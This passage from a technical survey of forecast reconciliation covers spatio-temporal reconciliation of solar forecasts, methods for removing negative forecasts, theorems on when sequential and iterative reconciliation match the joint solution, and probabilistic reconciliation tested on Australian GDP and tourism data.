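By 2021 a forecaster who wanted forecasts to add up across both series and time could reconcile in sequence, average the matrices, iterate or solve the joint problem. Nobody had yet shown when these methods give the same answer. The first results came from a replication of *Reconciling solar forecasts* (2019), in which Yagli and colleagues applied sequential reconciliation to Californian solar power. When Di Fonzo and Girolimetto reran the experiment in 2022, some of the forecasts did not add up over time, and many were negative, which makes no sense for solar power. *Solar Energy* published their study in 2023 as *Spatio-temporal reconciliation of solar forecasts*.

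### The solar experiment

The data are simulated hourly output from 318 solar plants. The plants belong to five transmission zones of 27, 73, 101, 86 and 31 plants, and the zones add up to the whole grid, which makes 324 series. The longest period is a day, which divides evenly into blocks of 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 hours, so each series has 60 time nodes a day. The full hierarchy has 19,440 nodes a day, of which 7,632 are bottom-level values.

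The design follows the rules of the Californian grid operator, which needs forecasts two days ahead. Each of the 350 replications uses the previous 14 days for training and forecasts the next 48 hours, but only the second day counts towards the score.

The base forecasts of each plant's hourly output come from a weather model run by the company 3TIER. All other base forecasts, which cover the plants in blocks of two hours or more and the zones and grid at every frequency, come from automatic exponential smoothing. The daily models have only 14 observations each.

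The two benchmarks are persistence, which uses the value measured 48 hours earlier as the forecast for each plant, and the 3TIER weather forecast. For both, summing the hourly plant values gives the forecasts for all the other nodes, so the benchmark forecasts always add up and are never negative.

### Eight sequences that were only four methods

Yagli and colleagues used either the identity matrix or structural weights in each of the two steps and tried both orders, which gives eight sequences. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto proved that the order makes no difference with these weights, so the eight sequences are only four distinct methods. Each method is coherent across series and across time and gives the same forecasts as a joint solution.

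The 2019 results did differ between the two orders, which surprised Di Fonzo and Girolimetto. After reading the published scripts, they guessed that the difference came from how the scripts computed the single-dimension steps.

Yagli and colleagues also tried four variants that reconciled only the plants over time and then reconciled all the series across space. The zones and the grid skipped the temporal step, and the resulting forecasts add up across space but not over time. For example, a zone's hourly forecasts do not sum to its daily forecast.

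### Forecasts below zero

Reconciliation produced negative hourly forecasts in all 350 replications. The base forecasts had very few, all from exponential smoothing for the zones and the grid (at most six series), because the weather model never predicts negative output. After joint reconciliation with structural weights, between 89 and all 324 series had at least one negative hourly forecast. At night a plant's weather forecast is zero, so even a small downward correction makes it negative.

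The choice of weights affected how far below zero the forecasts went. The lowest hourly base forecast was −15.6 in the units of the data. After reconciliation, the lowest value was −14.3 with structural weights but −69.2 with the identity matrix, because equal weights make a single plant absorb as much of a gap as the whole grid does. Negative daily forecasts were rare, occurring in 11 replications with the identity matrix and 4 with structural weights.

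Least-squares reconciliation can produce negative forecasts even when every base forecast is positive. Wickramasuriya, Turlach and Hyndman (2020), in *Optimal non-negative forecast reconciliation*, point this out for minimum trace. They added the condition that no forecast may be below zero and solved the resulting problem numerically.

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto used a much simpler method. They first reconciled the forecasts without requiring them to be non-negative. Then they set the negative forecasts at the bottom level, here the hourly plant values, to zero and added everything up again from there, because just replacing every negative forecast with zero would break the adding-up rules.

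The method can only raise the aggregates, so it introduces an upward bias. It always brings a negative bottom-level forecast closer to the actual value, which is zero or more, but it may make the aggregates less accurate. On the solar data, it improved the aggregates too. With structural weights, the error of the daily grid forecast fell from 16.2% to 15.7% of average output, compared with 15.9% for a numerical solver that imposes the condition exactly. At every frequency, the simple method was more accurate than the solver for at least 94% of the 324 series.

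### Accuracy by level and frequency

The table gives the normalised root mean squared error, as a percentage of the series' average value. Figures for the zones and the plants are averages over the series. The last six methods are coherent across series and across time, and set negative forecasts to zero.

| Method | Grid, hourly | Grid, daily | Zones, hourly | Zones, daily | Plants, hourly | Plants, daily |
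|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, summed | 34.6 | 20.2 | 43.2 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 30.7 |
| Weather forecasts, summed | 26.0 | 12.5 | 34.0 | 16.8 | 53.5 | 25.2 |
| Base forecasts | 27.9 | 18.2 | 34.2 | 20.9 | 53.5 | 25.8 |
| Sequential, identity | 30.7 | 17.9 | 39.2 | 21.7 | 51.5 | 26.7 |
| Sequential, structural | 26.7 | 16.2 | 33.1 | 19.6 | 46.7 | 24.7 |
| Sequential, only plants reconciled over time, structural | 26.2 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 46.3 | 25.0 |
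| Joint, structural | 26.6 | 15.7 | 33.0 | 19.0 | 46.5 | 24.0 |
| Averaging, variance weights | 23.6 | 13.6 | 30.2 | 16.9 | 44.5 | 22.2 |
| Joint, series variance | 23.6 | 13.6 | 30.2 | 17.0 | 44.4 | 22.3 |
| Joint, block-diagonal | 24.1 | 13.9 | 30.5 | 17.1 | 45.2 | 22.5 |
| Over time, then summed across plants | 23.5 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 16.8 | 44.4 | 22.1 |
| Across series, then summed over time | 21.2 | 10.8 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 49.9 | 23.7 |

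Using past errors to set the weights gave the biggest improvement. Replacing structural weights with one estimated variance per series and frequency cut the hourly grid error from 26.6% to 23.6%. Identity weights made the hourly zone forecasts worse than the base forecasts, and in one zone worse than persistence.

The weather forecasts are a hard benchmark to beat. Summing them gave a daily grid error of 12.5%, compared with 13.6% for the joint solution with series variances. Reconciliation mixes the weather forecasts with exponential smoothing forecasts for longer blocks, which were weak. For eight-hour blocks of the whole grid, the exponential smoothing models had an error of 35.3%, worse than persistence, while the summed weather forecasts had an error of 19.9%.

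The method in the last row of the table avoids this by reconciling only the hourly forecasts across space, using estimated variances, and then summing them over the day, so the models for longer blocks have no influence. It was the best method for the grid and the zones, except that the same method with structural weights had a slightly lower error for hourly zone forecasts (28.8% against 29.0%). For individual plants it was clearly worse than the methods that reconcile over time, at 49.9% against 44.4% for hourly forecasts. An operator who mainly needs the daily total for the grid would therefore choose a different method from the owner of a single plant. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto say these findings are neither conclusive nor generally valid, since they come from one simulated dataset.

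### Comparing ways to remove negative forecasts

The solar study left open whether setting negative forecasts to zero works on other data. *Non-Negative Forecast Reconciliation* (Girolimetto, 2025) tested this on the 525 monthly series of Australian visitor nights, with 85 forecast origins. The base forecasts could not be negative because they came from exponential smoothing on the logarithms of the data. But 239 of the monthly series contain at least one zero, and every reconciliation method produced some negative forecasts.

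He compared exact solvers with several shortcuts, including a new variant that keeps the aggregates fixed. His example is a total of 40 with parts of 35, −5 and 10. The new variant sets the −5 to zero and splits a reduction of 5 between the other two parts, in proportion to their sizes or squared sizes. The table compares the results with the exact least-squares solution under equal weights.

| Method | Total | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
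|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted reconciliation | 40 | 35 | −5 | 10 |
| Set to zero and sum again | 45 | 35 | 0 | 10 |
| Set to zero, keep the total, proportional | 40 | 31.1 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Set to zero, keep the total, squared | 40 | 30.4 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Exact, equal weights | 41.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 8.3 |

Summing again suits a forecaster who trusts the detailed forecasts, but keeping the total is better when the detailed series are erratic and the aggregates are more reliable. Girolimetto recommends squared proportions when many parts are close to zero, because the correction then falls mostly on the large parts.

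Every non-negative method was more accurate than the base forecasts. The gains over unrestricted reconciliation were mostly significant for the monthly bottom-level series but often not for the rest. The shortcuts that set negatives to zero took almost no extra computing time and were about as accurate as the exact solvers. They were sometimes more accurate, which can happen because the exact solution is optimal only for the assumed covariance matrix.

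Another shortcut fixes every negative forecast at zero, reconciles again with those zeros as extra constraints, and repeats until no negatives remain. On the tourism data it reached the same forecasts as the exact solvers, but it does not always do so. Girolimetto gives an example with two aggregates that share a part. Unrestricted reconciliation gives values of −1.34, 0.73 and −0.08 for the three parts, and the shortcut fixes both negative values at zero. In the exact solution only the first part is zero, and the third is 0.09, because raising the first part to zero changes the best values of the others. The shortcut cannot reach this solution because it never releases a forecast that it has fixed.

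Among the exact solvers, Girolimetto recommends block principal pivoting, which Wickramasuriya and colleagues used in 2020. A general quadratic solver produced the same forecasts but took much longer on cross-temporal hierarchies. The release notes of FoReco (2026) list the new procedures under the March 2026 version, so they are now easy to apply.

### When one pass is enough

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo stated the theory in full in a preprint of 2024, which *Statistical Methods & Applications* published in November 2025. They prove two theorems, and one of them explains why the eight solar sequences collapse into four methods. It has two conditions:

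- The cross-sectional step uses the same error covariance matrix $W$ in every period and at every frequency.
- The temporal step uses the same error covariance matrix, here called $V$, for every series.

Under these conditions, reconciling over time and then across series gives the same forecasts as the reverse order. These forecasts are coherent in both directions after a single pass, and the averaging and iterative methods produce them too. They are also the joint solution when the covariance matrix is the Kronecker product $\Omega = W\otimes V$.

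The order does not matter because the two steps act on different sides of the table of forecasts. Let $\hat Y$ be the table of base forecasts, with series as rows and periods as columns. When every column uses the same weights, cross-sectional reconciliation multiplies the table on the left by one matrix, $M_{cs}$. When every row uses the same weights, temporal reconciliation multiplies it on the right by one matrix, $M_{te}'$. The two orders are then

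$$(M_{cs}\hat Y)\,M_{te}' \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_{cs}\,(\hat Y M_{te}'),$$

which are equal because matrix multiplication is associative. The result adds up across series because $U'M_{cs}=0$, and over time because $Z'M_{te}=0$.

The link to the joint solution uses two rules for Kronecker products. The product $(A\otimes B)(C\otimes D)$ equals $AC\otimes BD$, and the inverse of $A\otimes B$ is $A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$. The cross-temporal summing matrix is $S\otimes R$. Substituting it and $\Omega = W\otimes V$ into the least-squares formula lets every factor split into a cross-sectional and a temporal part:

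$$M_{ct} = \big[S(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}\big]\otimes\big[R(R'V^{-1}R)^{-1}R'V^{-1}\big] = M_{cs}\otimes M_{te}.$$

The joint projection is therefore the Kronecker product of the two small ones. Applying it to the list of all forecasts is the same as multiplying the table on both sides.

A Kronecker covariance matrix greatly reduces the computation. The joint problem for the solar data has 11,808 independent equations. The forecaster can instead solve one system of 6 equations for the cross-sectional matrix and one of 36 for the temporal matrix, then combine the results by multiplication.

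The next table illustrates the result for the country with regions X and Y. The plain sequence failed on this example in the 2019 section because the cross-sectional step weighted annual and half-year forecasts differently. The table uses equal weights throughout, and each cell lists the forecasts for the year, the first half and the second half.

| Stage | Total | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 107, 51, 50 | 60, 28, 29 | 41, 20, 18 |
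| Over time only | 105, 53, 52 | 59, 29, 30 | 40, 21, 19 |
| Across series only | 105, 50, 49 | 62, 29, 30 | 43, 21, 19 |
| Both steps, in either order | 103, 52, 51 | 61, 30, 31 | 42, 22, 20 |

The intermediate forecasts differ, but both routes produce the same final forecasts, which are also the joint solution with the identity matrix. The cross-sectional step now splits the annual and half-year gaps in the same proportions, so it preserves coherence over time.

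Four of the standard choices meet the conditions. The identity matrix in both steps gives the joint solution with the identity matrix. Structural weights in both steps give the joint solution with structural weights, because each joint weight is the product of a cross-sectional count and a temporal one. The other two choices use the identity matrix in one dimension and structural weights in the other.

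### Why repeated steps can reach the joint solution

The remaining theorem covers the iterative procedure when one pass is not enough. In 2022, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto noticed that iteration with estimated variances approached the joint solution with series variances, whichever step came first. A tighter stopping rule brought the two closer in all 350 replications, but they had no proof that this would always happen. Tommaso Proietti then suggested treating the procedure as a series of alternating projections, and the 2024 preprint uses this idea to prove the convergence.

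Reconciling all the series over time, each with its own matrix, is equivalent to one large projection with a covariance matrix $\Sigma_{te}$ that covers every node. Reconciling every period across series is equivalent to another large projection, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma_{cs}$. If $\Sigma_{te}=\Sigma_{cs}$, both steps use the same measure of distance, and the iterated forecasts converge to the joint solution for that shared matrix.

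Each complete set of forecasts can be treated as one point in a space with a dimension for every node. The sets that add up across series form a subspace, and so do the sets that add up over time. Forecasts that add up both ways lie where the two subspaces meet. The joint solution is the point in that intersection closest to the base forecasts, with distance weighted by the inverse of the covariance matrix. If that matrix is diagonal, this is the ordinary distance after dividing each forecast by its standard error.

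Each step moves the current forecasts $x$ to the nearest point $Px$ of one subspace. For any fully coherent set $z$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|x-z\|^2 = \|x-Px\|^2 + \|Px-z\|^2 .$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $z$, so each step reduces the squared distance to every fully coherent set of forecasts by the same amount. The joint solution, which is the closest coherent set at the start, therefore remains the closest after every step. By a classical theorem on alternating projections, the forecasts converge to a coherent set. The closest coherent set to that limit is the limit itself, so the limit must be the joint solution. The argument is the same whichever step comes first.

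The equation holds only if both steps use the same weighted distance. If the steps use different weights, each step preserves which coherent point is nearest under its own distance but generally changes which is nearest under the other's. The forecasts may still converge to a coherent set, but that set depends on the path of the iterations and need not be the joint solution under either set of weights. Convergence is also no longer guaranteed, because a projection under one distance can increase the other distance.

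In the example from the 2019 section, the cross-sectional step gave the annual forecasts for X and Y negligible error variances, while the temporal step gave all forecasts equal variances. Iteration ended with annual forecasts of 100.3 for the Total, 59.7 for X and 40.7 for Y. If the temporal step had used the same variances as the cross-sectional step, both steps would have left X at 60 and Y at 41, which gives the joint solution's Total of 101. Iteration did not reach this solution because the temporal step, which treated all forecasts as equally reliable, had already lowered X to 59.

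The argument also fails when forecasts must be non-negative. Forecasts that add up and are never negative do not form a subspace, and for such sets Pythagoras' equation becomes an inequality. Alternating between two steps that each forbid negative values can still reach coherent, non-negative forecasts, but these will not generally be the closest to the original forecasts. Setting negative values to zero after an unrestricted reconciliation avoids the problem, because the theorems still apply to the reconciliation itself.

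### How often the conditions hold

The conditions for a single pass hold exactly when the weights come from the shape of the hierarchy, but rarely when they come from data. Under a Kronecker covariance matrix, the covariance between two errors is the product of a factor for the two series and a factor for the two periods. So if one region's monthly errors have twice the standard deviation of another's, its annual errors must too, and the correlation between the two regions must be the same at every frequency. This is implausible in the solar data, because the hourly plant forecasts come from a weather model and the two-hourly ones from exponential smoothing.

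A forecaster could impose this structure anyway, as a simplification. For the 111 tourism series, it would replace about 4.8 million variances and covariances with about 6,600. It is attractive because it would keep some correlations in both dimensions, but neither solar study tested a Kronecker product of estimated matrices.

The condition for convergence is also restrictive. The matrix $\Sigma_{cs}$ has no correlations between errors in different periods because cross-sectional reconciliation handles each period separately, and $\Sigma_{te}$ has none between errors in different series because temporal reconciliation handles each series separately. The two matrices can therefore be equal only if both are diagonal, so the theorem covers variance weights but not methods that estimate correlations.

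Diagonal weights are nevertheless common, especially in very large hierarchies. *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (2026), which describes work at Amazon, uses them together with a constraint that forecasts can't be negative. The weights put series of different sizes on a common scale. A change of $1,000 is negligible in the total sales of a multinational company but large for an item that sells $5,000 a month.

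With diagonal weights, the joint solution is the better choice. In the solar experiment, iteration with variance weights took more time and memory than any other method, and the joint solution gave the forecasts that iteration only approaches. Averaging was also slower than the joint solution and does not converge to it. The averaged forecasts still depended on the order of the steps, with an hourly grid error of 23.6% when the temporal step came first and 24.2% when the cross-sectional step came first. For identity and structural weights, the single pass was the fastest method and used the least memory.

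The most accurate combinations in the earlier tests estimate correlations, so neither theorem covers them. One example is the iterative method that ranked first on the Australian GDP data. No one has proved what such a procedure converges to, or that the order of its steps doesn't matter.

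## 2023 to 2024: From single numbers to probability distributions

All the methods so far give one number for each node, but planners often need a range. A hotel that hires for the expected number of January guests will be understaffed in roughly half of all Januaries. How many extra people it should hire depends on how likely a much busier month is, and on whether turning guests away costs more than paying idle staff. Two regions with the same forecast may need different plans if visitor numbers vary much more in one.

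Ranges are harder to make consistent than single numbers because their limits do not add up. Suppose the forecast errors of two regions are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. The standard deviation of their total is 5, not 7, because a high outcome in one region often coincides with a low one in the other. The regional 90% ranges extend 4.9 and 6.6 above their forecasts, but the range for the total extends only 8.2. A planner who adds the two regional limits gets 11.5 and prepares for a peak that is much less likely than they think.

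### What it means for a distribution to add up

*Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (2023) defines a probabilistic forecast as coherent when each aggregate has the same distribution as the sum of its parts. A forecast can meet this definition even if almost none of its individual scenarios add up. This happens, for example, when a forecaster draws the national figure from the distribution of the regional sum but independently of the regional figures.

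Girolimetto and colleagues use a stricter definition in their paper on cross-temporal probabilistic reconciliation. They start with a probability distribution for the bottom-level values and use the summing matrix to derive all the other nodes. Every scenario the distribution can produce then adds up across series and across time.

Base forecasts give a different kind of distribution, $\hat\nu$, which spreads its probability over scenarios that mostly do not add up. Let $\psi$ be a rule that turns any set of forecasts into a coherent one, such as joint least-squares reconciliation. For a set $A$ of coherent scenarios, the reconciled probability is

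$$\tilde\nu(A)=\hat\nu\big(\{x:\psi(x)\in A\}\big),$$

which is the total base probability of all the scenarios that the rule moves into $A$. It follows that a forecaster can draw scenarios from the base distribution and reconcile each one as if it were an ordinary set of forecasts. The results are draws from the reconciled distribution. Panagiotelis and colleagues had proved this for hierarchies across series, and the proof carries over to the cross-temporal case.

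The table shows three such draws for the first section's example of a country with two regions. The base forecasts are 100, 60 and 30, and their errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 4, 5 and 1. Reconciliation splits each draw's gap among the three series in the ratio 4 : 5 : 1.

| Draw | Country, region 1, region 2 | Gap | After reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103, 58, 31 | 14 | 97.4, 65.0, 32.4 |
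| 2 | 99, 63, 29 | 7 | 96.2, 66.5, 29.7 |
| 3 | 98, 57, 30 | 11 | 93.6, 62.5, 31.1 |

Other papers define the reconciled distribution differently. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) conditions the base distribution on the gaps being zero, which also works for rules that are not sums. When the base forecasts are normally distributed, this gives the same result as least squares with their error covariance matrix. Least squares would produce fractions for counts, so *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) uses a matrix of weights to move probability from combinations of counts that don't add up to combinations that do. Girolimetto and colleagues treat only continuous quantities.

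### Two ways to draw the base scenarios

The Gaussian approach assumes that the base forecast errors follow a multivariate normal distribution. With base forecasts $\hat x$ and error covariance matrix $\Omega$, and with $M$ as the matrix that reconciles the forecasts, the reconciled distribution is also normal, with

$$\text{mean } M\hat x \quad\text{and covariance matrix } M\Omega M' .$$

In the example, the reconciled variances are 2.4, 2.5 and 0.9, as in the first section, and the 90% range for the country moves from 96.7–103.3 to 93.5–98.5. The errors of the two regions were uncorrelated before reconciliation but now have a covariance of −0.5, because the national forecast contains information about the regions' sum. If region 1 turns out higher than forecast, region 2 is more likely to turn out lower. With this covariance, the variance of the regions' sum equals the variance for the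 country: 2.5 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.4.

A forecaster can generate scenarios by drawing from the base distribution and reconciling each draw. Equivalently, they can compute the reconciled mean and covariance matrix, draw only the bottom-level values, and sum them. In *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework*, Wickramasuriya (2021) gave a theoretical reason for using minimum trace here. If the base distribution is Gaussian, minimum trace minimises the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast for giving the actual outcome a low probability density.

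The bootstrap approach assumes no particular distribution and reuses past errors instead. For a forecast one year ahead it works as follows:

1. Fit a model to every series at every frequency, and keep all the one-step-ahead residuals.
2. Pick one past year at random.
3. Take the residuals of that year for all series and all frequencies together. For quarterly data this means one annual, two half-yearly and four quarterly residuals for each series.
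4. Feed these residuals into the fitted models as if they were the coming year's shocks, which gives one scenario for every node.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, say 1,000 times, and reconcile each scenario.

Step 3 preserves the dependence between errors. If a recession made the models overestimate wages, consumption and annual GDP in the same year, the scenario includes all three errors.

The drawback is that there are few years to pick from, and each always gives the same scenario. With ten years of training data, the 1,000 draws contain at most ten different scenarios. The Gaussian approach can produce scenarios between and beyond those of the past, but it has to assume the shape of the distribution.

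### Why one-step residuals miss the dependence between periods

Multiplying the error covariance matrix by a constant doesn't change reconciled single-number forecasts. The Gaussian approach also uses the matrix to set the width of the prediction intervals, so the scale of its entries has to be right too. One-step residuals are a poor basis for estimating these entries.

At the end of December, a forecaster predicts both halves of the next year for a half-yearly series in which each value depends on the previous one with a coefficient of $\phi$. The error for the first half is a new shock, $\varepsilon_1$. The error for the second half is $\varepsilon_2+\phi\,\varepsilon_1$, because the first half's shock carries over. If each shock has variance $\sigma^2$, the errors have variances of $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2(1+\phi^2)$ and a covariance of $\phi\sigma^2$.

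One-step residuals contain none of this, because the one-step forecast for the second half already uses the actual value of the first half. Its error is $\varepsilon_2$, which is unrelated to $\varepsilon_1$. A matrix estimated from one-step residuals therefore has a covariance of about zero between the two halves and gives both the same variance.

The difference can be large. One series in the paper's simulation has $\phi=1.34$ and $\sigma=0.9$. The errors in its two half-year forecasts have true variances of 0.81 and 2.26 and a covariance of 1.09, so the error variance of their annual sum is 0.81 + 2.26 + 2 × 1.09 = 5.25. Using one-step residuals gives 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, which makes the annual range only a little over half as wide as it should be.

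Multi-step residuals solve the problem. For each past year, the forecaster uses the fitted models to predict every period of that year from the end of the year before, and records the errors. With quarterly data, the first quarter's residual is one step ahead and the fourth quarter's is four steps ahead. Each year supplies one row of errors like those in the real forecast, and the covariance matrix of these rows includes the carry-over. The bootstrap can use one-step residuals because step 4 runs them through the model, which carries each shock into later periods.

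### Letting the year start in any month

Multi-step residuals still give only one row of residuals per year. Girolimetto and colleagues get more rows by letting the year start in any period. For example, six half-years $y_1,\dots,y_6$ contain three ordinary years, $y_1+y_2$, $y_3+y_4$ and $y_5+y_6$, and two shifted ones, $y_2+y_3$ and $y_4+y_5$. The forecaster fits a model to the ordinary years, applies it to the shifted ones without re-estimating, and pools the residuals. Ten years of quarterly data give 37 overlapping years instead of 10.

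The extra rows add less information than the same number of independent rows would, because a year starting in April shares three of its four quarters with the one starting in January. The method also assumes that one model fits every shifted version of the series. This holds for seasonal ARIMA models, which describe seasonality through lags, such as the same quarter a year earlier. It can fail for exponential smoothing, which estimates a separate effect for each season, because an effect estimated for January and February together does not apply to February and March. They therefore used overlapping residuals for GDP, where the base models were ARIMA, but not for tourism.

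### Four ways to build the covariance matrix

Even with more rows, a few decades of data are not enough to estimate every entry in the full matrix separately, but the adding-up rules determine some of the entries. In the half-yearly example, the annual variance of 5.25 followed from the three half-yearly entries, so it needed no separate estimate. Girolimetto and colleagues compare four structures that rely on the rules to different degrees. The table counts the entries in each structure for the larger tourism dataset, which has 525 monthly series, including 304 detailed series, one for each combination of 76 regions and four purposes of travel.

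| Structure | Nodes whose errors it uses | Number of nodes | Variances and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | All series at all frequencies | 525 × 28 = 14,700 | 108,052,350 |
| Detailed-series | Detailed series at all frequencies | 304 × 28 = 8,512 | 36,231,328 |
| High-frequency | All series, monthly only | 525 × 12 = 6,300 | 19,848,150 |
| Bottom-level | Detailed series, monthly only | 304 × 12 = 3,648 | 6,655,776 |

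The forecaster estimates the smaller matrix, $\Sigma$, and expands it to all nodes with the summing matrices $S$ (across series) and $R$ (over time). For the bottom-level structure, the full matrix is

$$\Omega=(S\otimes R)\,\Sigma\,(S\otimes R)' .$$

The high-frequency structure only sums over time, so it replaces $S$ with an identity matrix, while the detailed-series structure only sums across series, so it replaces $R$ with an identity matrix.

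The smallest structure has 94% fewer entries than the global one, but still far too many for the data. The first tourism forecast uses eleven years of data, which give 40,128 bottom-level residuals for 6.7 million entries. Shrinkage is therefore still useful, but its effect depends on the structure. Shrinking the global matrix weakens every correlation, including those between a region's monthly and annual errors, even though the year is the sum of its months. Shrinking the high-frequency matrix first and then expanding it keeps that link exact.

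The three reduced matrices cannot be inverted, so the paper adds a small constant $\omega$ to the diagonal before using them as reconciliation weights. For the bottom-level structure this has a surprising consequence. Let $H'$ be the constraint matrix. Since $H'(S\otimes R)=0$, the expanded matrix drops out of the reconciliation formula and only the constant remains:

$$M = I-\omega H\,(\omega H'H)^{-1}H' = I-H(H'H)^{-1}H' .$$

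This is the same as reconciling with the identity matrix, whatever $\Sigma$ is, because errors that add up give no information about how to divide a gap. The bottom-level structure is therefore useful for drawing scenarios but not for weighting them, and reconciliation moves the centre of their distribution without changing its spread. The paper argues that assuming errors add up is reasonable because any sensible set of base forecasts nearly adds up.

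### Scoring a distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a forecast distribution for one node with the value that occurred. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value of at most $z$, and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'| ,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 when $y\le z$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between draws, so that a forecaster doesn't lose points merely for admitting uncertainty. Lower scores are better.

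Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 90 and 110, and the outcome is 100. Each draw is 10 away from the outcome. Two independent draws differ by 20 half the time and are equal otherwise, so their average distance is 10. The CRPS subtracts half of that distance, so the score is 10 − 5 = 5. A forecast that gives equal chances to 80 and 120 scores 10. A single-number forecast of 110 also scores 10, because the CRPS of a forecast with no spread is its absolute error.

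The energy score applies the same idea to many series at once. If $\mathbf X$, $\mathbf X'$ and $\mathbf y$ are lists of values for all series,

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,\mathbf y)=\mathbb E\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf X'\rVert ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. It also depends on whether the forecast gets the relations between series right. Because it doesn't rescale the series, the largest ones dominate it.

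As with the relative MSE, the paper divides each CRPS by that of a benchmark, here the unreconciled bootstrap forecasts, and takes the geometric mean of the ratios across series. A value below 1 can therefore come from better base scenarios, reconciliation, or both.

### A simulation with a known answer

The simulation has one total and two parts, observed every half-year. Each part's value depends on its previous two values, with coefficients taken from historical records of lynx and hare pelts. The shocks to the two parts have a correlation of −0.8. In each of 500 replications, the authors fitted models to 500 years of data and forecast one year ahead.

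Because they knew the process, they could compute the true covariance matrix and measure each estimate's distance from it. The table gives this distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries) for Gaussian scenarios.

| Residuals and stage | Global | Detailed-series | High-frequency | Bottom-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, base | 17.6 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| One-step, after joint reconciliation | 18.6 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 21.8 |
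| Multi-step, base | 7.7 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Multi-step, after joint reconciliation | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The reconciled rows use the block-diagonal weights from the 2020 section. With multi-step residuals, reconciliation brings all four structures equally close to the truth, but it does not correct a matrix that lacks the dependence between periods. The bootstrap went from 8.3 before reconciliation to 3.2 after it.

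Plain bottom-up forecasting did at least as well as joint reconciliation here, with a relative CRPS of 0.900 compared with 0.916 for the joint method with block-diagonal weights. The paper attributes this to the half-yearly models for the two parts, which were already good, so mixing in weaker forecasts from other levels did not help. It also notes that 500 years of data hide any advantage of estimating fewer entries.

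### Australian GDP

The first application uses the same 95 quarterly series, 91 forecast origins and ARIMA base models as the 2020 point forecasts, with 1,000 base scenarios for each origin. The Gaussian draws use only the global and high-frequency structures, because the two breakdowns of GDP do not give a unique set of detailed series.

They compared joint reconciliation with partly bottom-up methods, which reconcile in one dimension and sum in the other. In the GDP test, these methods reconcile the quarterly forecasts across series and then add them up to get half-year and annual forecasts. The table uses Gaussian scenarios from the high-frequency structure with overlapping multi-step residuals.

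| Method | CRPS, all | CRPS, quarterly | CRPS, annual | Energy, all | Energy, annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap base forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian base forecasts | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Partly bottom-up, shrinkage | 0.976 | 1.029 | 0.914 | 0.973 | 0.900 |
| Partly bottom-up, variance weights | 0.898 | 0.956 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.783 |
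| Joint, series variance | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.830 | 0.864 | 0.786 |
| Joint, block-diagonal | 0.930 | 0.989 | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| Joint, high-frequency shrinkage | 1.001 | 1.061 | 0.931 | 0.992 | 0.913 |

Joint reconciliation with series variances lowered the CRPS by about 8% compared with the Gaussian base forecasts. The simpler partly bottom-up method with variance weights did about as well, and slightly better on the energy score. Both were significantly better than the base forecasts at every frequency. Methods that estimate correlations did worse, most likely because 10 to 32 years of data is too little. The joint method with high-frequency shrinkage, the only one in the table to use the new structures for its weights, brought no overall improvement.

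Overlapping residuals improved the best methods. Joint reconciliation with series variances scored 0.895 with them and 0.912 without them, where lower is better. The same method scored 0.926 with bootstrap scenarios. The authors attribute this to the small number of past years available for resampling.

### Tourism by region and purpose

The second application uses the 525 monthly series of visitor nights from January 1998 to December 2016, with exponential smoothing on the logarithms and 85 forecast origins, as in Girolimetto's later test of non-negative methods. The forecasts cover one year ahead at six frequencies, from monthly to annual, again with 1,000 scenarios for each origin. Negative draws are set to zero, and the set-to-zero method from the solar study is applied after reconciliation.

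The next table uses Gaussian scenarios from the bottom-level structure. The partly bottom-up method uses shrinkage to reconcile the monthly forecasts across series, then sums them over time.

| Method | CRPS, all | CRPS, monthly | CRPS, annual | Energy, all | Energy, annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap base forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian base forecasts | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.951 | 0.937 |
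| Partly bottom-up, shrinkage | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.879 | 0.766 |
| Joint, structural | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.912 | 0.818 |
| Joint, series variance | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.840 |
| Joint, block-diagonal | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.935 | 0.891 | 0.787 |
| Joint, high-frequency shrinkage | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.838 |
| Joint, detailed-series shrinkage | 1.019 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.860 | 0.735 |

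The joint method with block-diagonal weights had the best CRPS, and at the monthly frequency it was significantly better than all the others. Its gain over the Gaussian base forecasts was only 2.3%, much smaller than the gain on GDP. Structural weights, which need no past errors, did almost as well.

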